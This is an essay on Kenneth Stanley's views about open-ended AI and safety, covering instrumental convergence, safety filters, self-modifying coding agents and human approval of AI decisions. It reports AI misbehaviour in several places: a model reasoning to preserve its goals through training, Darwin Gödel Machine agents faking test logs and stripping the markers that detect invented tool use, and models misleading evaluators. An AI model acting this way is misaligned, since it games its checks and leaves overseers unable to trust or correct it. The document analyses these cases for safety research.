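As Stanley says, the system with ten interests does much better by spreading its resources than by spending them all on Pluto. But taking people's resources raises the value for both systems by 41%, because resources are useful for every interest. If human civilisation were one of the ten interests and taking the resources destroyed it, the other nine would still be worth 42.4, well above 31.6. The system would hold back only if people mattered to it much more than its other interests did. It would also lose all ten interests if it were switched off.

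Stanley could object that adding up interests and choosing the highest total is what an optimiser does, and he denies that a superintelligence would work that way. A system that took the next interesting step might never plan to gather resources. But interesting experiments can take years and a lot of equipment, and the system would have to stay on and keep its equipment until they finished. That would give it some of the motives on Bostrom's list without any final goal. Evolution, Stanley's favourite open-ended process, also has no objective on his account, yet it has produced many organisms that compete for food and avoid being eaten.

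One current language model, GLM-5.3, already shows signs of such reasoning. The safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo Research warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

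This happened only occasionally, and GLM-5.3 is not the open-ended superintelligence that Stanley has in mind. But if developers reach superintelligence through today's kind of training, which can teach models to seek reward, the system may have goals whether or not goals are good for creativity. Stanley would then have shown at most that the system would be more creative without them.

### How dangerous Stanley thinks it is

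Stanley does not think a superintelligence without goals would be safe. In the debate he called open-endedness "a different kind of danger", and complained that people on both sides of the argument about catastrophe ignore it. As a result, their precautions may not suit the systems that actually arrive. An open-ended system explores without a set destination, so nobody can predict from its aims where it will end up. Stanley acknowledged that some things will be both interesting and dangerous.

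Stanley said the probability of catastrophe is not zero but declined to give a figure. His intuition changed from day to day, he saw good arguments on both sides, and he did not want a number to distract from his point about open-endedness. He was also torn because AI could greatly reduce suffering but also cause human extinction.

His reluctance is understandable, but it leaves unclear how his argument should change anyone's estimate of the risk. He believes a superintelligence would have no drive to gather resources and would avoid extreme acts, which would make it safer than Shapira fears. But he also believes nobody can predict what it would find interesting, which may make it more dangerous. Without some way of weighing these points, his view is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

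In 2022 Stanley told SuperDataScience that a bad future would be one where machines replace people and diminish their self-expression. He said an image generator trained on all existing art is good at blending it, but if people then stopped making art, there would be nothing new. Likewise, if everyone had stopped photographing offices in the 1970s, a generator could only supply pictures of 1970s offices. This harm could happen slowly, without a superintelligence or any system resisting human control. He hoped AI would instead help people realise ideas they lacked the talent to carry out.

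That hope shaped his plans after leaving OpenAI. He said in the same interview that he was starting a company that would keep humans at the centre. He co-founded Maven, a social network that encourages chance encounters instead of rewarding popularity. In November 2024, Through Conversations' *How AGI Will Reshape Humanity* introduced him as Maven's former chief executive. In the debate, published in January 2025, he said that concern about the danger was a large part of why he had stopped doing machine learning research, and that he had not been sure he could be proud of the work.

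Tech Brew reported that by the end of May 2025 he was back in the field as senior vice president of open-endedness at Lila Sciences. The company wants to build AI that far exceeds people across the sciences and runs its own experiments in robotic laboratories. He still held the post in September 2026, with a team of nine. Lila Sciences says he joined because he could assemble a team for fundamental research on open-endedness, and because the team would work alongside scientists and robots in physical laboratories. Neither reason addresses the unease he had described in the debate. AI systems can use the laboratories to run the experiments that he says even a superintelligence would need.

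He may think the danger is still some way off. In 2025 he told Tech Brew that creativity was "not something that happens reliably right now" in AI. Thomas Sheppard, a researcher on his team, said in 2026 that truly transformative creativity would probably take another breakthrough. If so, powerful systems built before that breakthrough will not be open-ended, and Stanley's reasons for doubting instrumental convergence will not apply to them.

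## Can an open-ended system be kept safe?

Stanley does not think people can avoid the dangers of open-endedness by not building open-ended AI. In September 2022 Jon Krohn, the host of SuperDataScience, asked him how to stop open-ended algorithms from doing something dangerous. Stanley replied that people seem to want to create very intelligent machines and release them into the world, where humans and machines will build on each other's ideas. Civilisation is already open-ended, and he thinks it will stay that way once AIs join it, even if nobody runs an open-ended algorithm.

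He is probably right about the system as a whole, but that doesn't settle how far its parts can be restricted. Civilisation is open-ended, and governments still restrict who may work with dangerous viruses. People could likewise limit how fast AIs act, what they may build and which decisions they may make alone.

Stanley wants researchers to study such controls. He regards open-ended algorithms as a small, enclosed version of the future world, where researchers can experiment more safely. The comparison is limited because an experimenter can stop a bad run and start again, which is not possible in the real world.

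### A high bar and a safety bar

Stanley told Krohn that controlling an open-ended system is "basically a paradox", because open-endedness is about not imposing control. But he also said that these systems need constraints to work. A system without any tries everything at random, and nearly everything it produces is garbage. In evolution, for example, an organism must carry the machinery to copy itself, which Stanley considers a very high bar. If a god instead gave a child to every creature above a certain mass, he said, big inert blobs would do perfectly well and evolution would be much less interesting.

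A constraint can also make a system safer, Stanley said, but the tighter it is, the less the system will create and explore. He said that too much safety would end in stagnation and that people have to decide what risk they will tolerate, but he did not say how much safety would be too much. Krohn summed this up by saying that creativity and constraints are inversely related, although in the story about the blobs, the weaker constraint ruins creativity.

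Both of Stanley's claims can be true, because how productive a demand is depends on what it takes to meet it, not on how high it sets the bar. If the god raised the demand from one tonne to ten, the blobs would just be bigger. Self-copying is a better demand because meeting it takes complicated machinery, which evolution can go on modifying.

Any constraint reduces what a system may produce, but it can also help a search find more interesting candidates. A search can test only a limited number of candidates, so a rule that removes mostly dull ones leaves more tests for the rest. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 candidates are interesting, and a rule discards 500 of the 1,000, including only one of those 10. Then 1,000 tests of the remaining candidates would find 18 interesting ones instead of 10.

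A safety rule discards candidates because they are dangerous, and it would have this benefit only if most of the dangerous candidates were dull. Stanley accepts that some things are both interesting and dangerous, so some loss of creativity is likely. How much is lost depends largely on how often the rule blocks harmless candidates by mistake.

### What an imperfect filter does

Two illustrations with invented numbers show why mistakes matter so much here. In the first, a safety filter checks every step of a lineage and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless steps. If a discovery lies 20 steps away and a blocked step ends the lineage, the share of harmless lineages that get there is

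0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So a filter that correctly allows 95% of harmless steps still ends almost two thirds of the lineages. This supports Stanley's fear of stagnation, but the calculation assumes that each lineage has only one route. If every blocked step had an alternative that the filter evaluated independently, about 95% of the lineages would survive.

In the second illustration, a system produces a million outputs, 1,000 of them harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones, so ten still get through. Second chances make this worse, because a harmful step can also come back in another form.

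| | No second chance | One second chance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless 20-step lineages that survive | 36% | 95% |
| Harmful outputs that pass, out of 1,000 | 10 | about 20 |

Here a large gain in creativity comes with ten more harmful outputs. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether those outputs are a nuisance, such as offensive pictures, or a potential catastrophe, such as workable recipes for a new virus.

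### Breeding foxes and releasing toads

Two of Stanley's regular collaborators, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, examined this trade-off without him in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020). The paper compares two societies that want the same new technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that make it easier to build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may tell each other, which would probably slow progress badly. The paper does not say where between these a society should settle, and it offers few confident recommendations.

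It does give examples of people trying to steer evolution. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and others bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". The breeders could inspect every generation and choose which animals bred, but nobody could do that with the toads once they were loose. Stanley expects people to release intelligent machines and then react to them, which looks more like releasing the toads.

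Ecoffet and colleagues also explain why a designer's influence is indirect. The designer has an aim, the search rewards something else that might lead to it, and the agents that emerge have drives of their own. Evolution, for example, rewarded reproduction and produced people who use birth control. Safety researchers usually treat such a gap as a fault to fix, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that much of what people value, including art and justice, exists because humans do not devote themselves to reproducing. That is a fair point about humans, but it gives no reason to expect an AI's departures from its training to be good.

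A later position paper makes the difficulty of prediction more exact. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, use the definition of open-endedness from the Google DeepMind paper. Imagine someone who has watched a system up to time t, and let L(t, u) be their expected error in predicting what it will produce at a later time u. An open-ended system must satisfy two conditions:

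- Novelty: for every later time u there is a still later time v at which L(t, v) > L(t, u).
- Learnability: someone who keeps watching until a time s between t and v predicts better, so L(s, v) < L(t, v).

Novelty makes any safety test go out of date, because the system will always produce something harder to foresee. Sheth and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee safety in advance. Their learnability condition is more encouraging, since it makes continuous monitoring useful. An unpredictable system is also not necessarily dangerous. For example, nobody could foresee what Picbreeder's users would breed, but the system could only produce pictures.

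They propose several kinds of constraint. One keeps exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. Another limits how much each output may differ from the last, so that reviewers can keep up. Small changes can still add up to a large one, especially if each accepted output becomes the starting point for the next. The paper also suggests building safety conditions into Minimal Criterion Coevolution, an algorithm Stanley developed with Jonathan Brant.

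A revised version, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning and is less sweeping than its title. Sheth and colleagues are mainly concerned about deployment without constraints where failures could be severe or irreversible. They say they do not want to hold back creativity in general until researchers fully understand safety. They also maintain that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse, but they support this with examples rather than a derivation. A more accurate filter could improve safety without reducing speed or novelty, so the trilemma can hold only for systems that already use the best available methods.

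The revision includes a real case that resembles what Stanley predicted. The AI agent OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, and a community registry eventually offered more than 5,400 skills for it. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Ordinary software that spreads quickly has security holes too, so this is weak evidence of a danger specific to open-endedness. But it shows that people and AI tools built on each other's work faster than anyone checked it.

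### A program that rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how constraints and safeguards work in an experiment. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent improves by rewriting the code around the model, which stays fixed.

1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
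2. Have it study the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and propose an improvement.
3. Have it write that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, and otherwise discard it.

The last step is a constraint much like reproduction in evolution, because an agent that cannot edit code cannot produce a successor. About half of the new agents met this constraint. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a test based on problems in real software projects, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

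Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. For Polyglot, the table gives results on a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the agent with the best score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

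Keeping old agents helped a lot, and two of the steps towards the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score. These results are good evidence for Stanley's view of stepping stones. But the system still has an objective, because scores influence which agents are used to produce new ones. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that a truly open-ended process would not be tied to a single objective.

The archive's rule did not address safety, so the researchers added separate safeguards. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and could change only their own code. The archive recorded every modification. The researchers found cheating but no malicious behaviour.

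Sakana AI's own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, reports that agents sometimes wrote a fake record of running software tests and passing them. An agent would later read the fake record and take it as proof that its code had passed. The researchers then set the system to fix this problem, scoring agents on three tasks. Each agent's code put markers in the records when it really used a tool, and checking code that the agents could not see used these markers to detect invented tool use. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone.

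Isolation could not have prevented this, because the agent changed only code that it was allowed to change. Sakana AI says the record of modifications helped expose it quickly. The researchers also knew exactly what the markers were for, which helped. A subtler trick in a longer program would be harder to spot. The researchers saw more cheating when agents could read the code that checked them, which suggests keeping that code where agents can't access it.

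That may become harder. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, *Hyperagents*, that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. Such an agent may use a modification before anyone has tested it. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a system one part that it cannot modify and that can halt the rest.

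### Safety as a deceptive objective

In October 2025 Stanley told Jim O'Shaughnessy that it is dangerous to pursue airtight, everlasting safety as an objective, and gave safety from AI as an example. Someone who accepts only steps that look safe could end up in more danger, because those steps may make the world less safe and the steps that lead to safety may look unsafe. Checks and balances that once worked can also become harmful as society changes. He concluded that the safest institution is probably one that can evolve, and that people need some room to do things that are not clearly safe.

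His own definitions conflict with part of this. By his distinction, humanity's survival is a constraint rather than an objective, because humanity has survived so far, and reproduction is a constraint for living things in the same way. Nothing in the maze or Picbreeder experiments suggests that insisting on a constraint leads people astray. Sheth and colleagues recommend using constraints to shape exploration without fully specifying its goals.

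Stanley could reply that reproduction is easy to check, because an organism either leaves offspring or does not, while nobody can check today whether a new technology will destroy humanity in 30 years. Regulators have to rely on signs such as test results, and a reassuring sign can mislead just as a rising score can. This reply is a sound warning about how people measure safety, but it does not show that it is wrong to insist on human survival.

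A more serious problem is that people can learn from errors only if they survive them. When one lineage dies out, evolution carries on with the others, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can go back to an earlier agent, but humanity has no backup. If each of 1,000 experiments had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an irrecoverable disaster, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

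Ecoffet and colleagues raised this problem in 2020 under the name "selective discovery". They ask how a search can find good things without ever trying a catastrophic one, and how much effort that would take. As a harmless test, they suggest a novelty search that must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. This requires some foresight, which Stanley thinks is scarce, but avoiding a region that looks dangerous takes much less of it than planning a route to a distant discovery.

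O'Shaughnessy defended Stanley's argument with an example from finance. US Treasury bills are very safe in the short term, but over many decades they have earned far less than shares. He also cited the physicist David Deutsch as holding that locking everything down is the least safe policy of all. The finance example works well for losses that an investor can recover from, but someone wiped out by the first crash never receives the long-term return.

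Stanley thinks some failures are unacceptable. Complaining about excessive caution, he told O'Shaughnessy that when something bad happens, "sometimes that's okay" and sometimes it is not. He was talking about things like misspent money, and he gave no rule for deciding which failures are acceptable. The obvious test is whether anyone could recover from the failure. Sheth and colleagues come close to this test when they answer critics who fear that safety measures will be useless or stifling. They argue that studying risks early can preserve the benefits of open-ended AI and prevent hasty overregulation later.

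The ability to evolve does not make an institution safe either. In Stanley's account, evolution keeps whatever continues to reproduce, and a regulator could survive for a long time by pleasing the companies it regulates. To become safer, it would have to learn about failures, tell whether a new rule had helped, and change its rules before the next failure. Sheth and colleagues propose AI overseers that evolve alongside the system they watch and might be open-ended themselves. These overseers might keep up better than a human institution, but somebody would then have to predict what they will do.

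### Asking people first

When Liron Shapira asked him about policy in the January 2025 episode of Doom Debates, Stanley offered only tentative suggestions. He thought people should have to approve an AI's very large decisions, probably forever. He also suggested looking at how institutions have kept human creativity under control.

An approval rule for very large decisions has to define "very large". A plan to spend half of the world's resources on a particle accelerator clearly qualifies. But if Stanley is right about stepping stones, the size of a decision is a poor guide to its consequences. Nobody would have asked for special approval to improve a vacuum tube. The rule would stop an AI from suddenly seizing resources, but it would do much less to prevent a long series of small discoveries from leading to something dangerous.

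The AI must also be unable to act without approval, and the people who approve its actions must understand them. Sheth and colleagues warn that language models can learn to mislead their evaluators. They recommend that automatic monitors that use little compute check everything and pass the worrying cases to better monitors. Reviewers could still face an enormous workload. The two filters imagined earlier, combined into one and run on a million outputs, would block about 51,000 of them, and only 990 of those would be harmful. Reviewers who find that 98 of every 100 alarms are false may soon stop looking closely.

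Reviewers could also become too cautious. Stanley told O'Shaughnessy about a university compliance officer who made it almost impossible for him to start a company, because the officer's only incentive was to make sure everything followed the rules. Someone who approves an AI's plans would be in much the same position, since they would be blamed for any disaster but get no credit for a discovery. If AI plans are always going to need approval, reviewers need some incentive to approve them to avoid the stagnation Stanley fears.

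His other suggestion, learning from existing institutions, has some precedents. Ecoffet and colleagues mention security researchers, who try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and biodefence researchers, who must balance secrecy against the public's need for safety information. They caution that it is unclear how well such lessons would apply to open-ended algorithms. Human researchers have careers and reputations to lose, and their work usually takes long enough for others to object. For similar institutions to restrain AIs, some person or company would have to answer for what each AI does, and the AIs would have to work slowly enough for people to step in.
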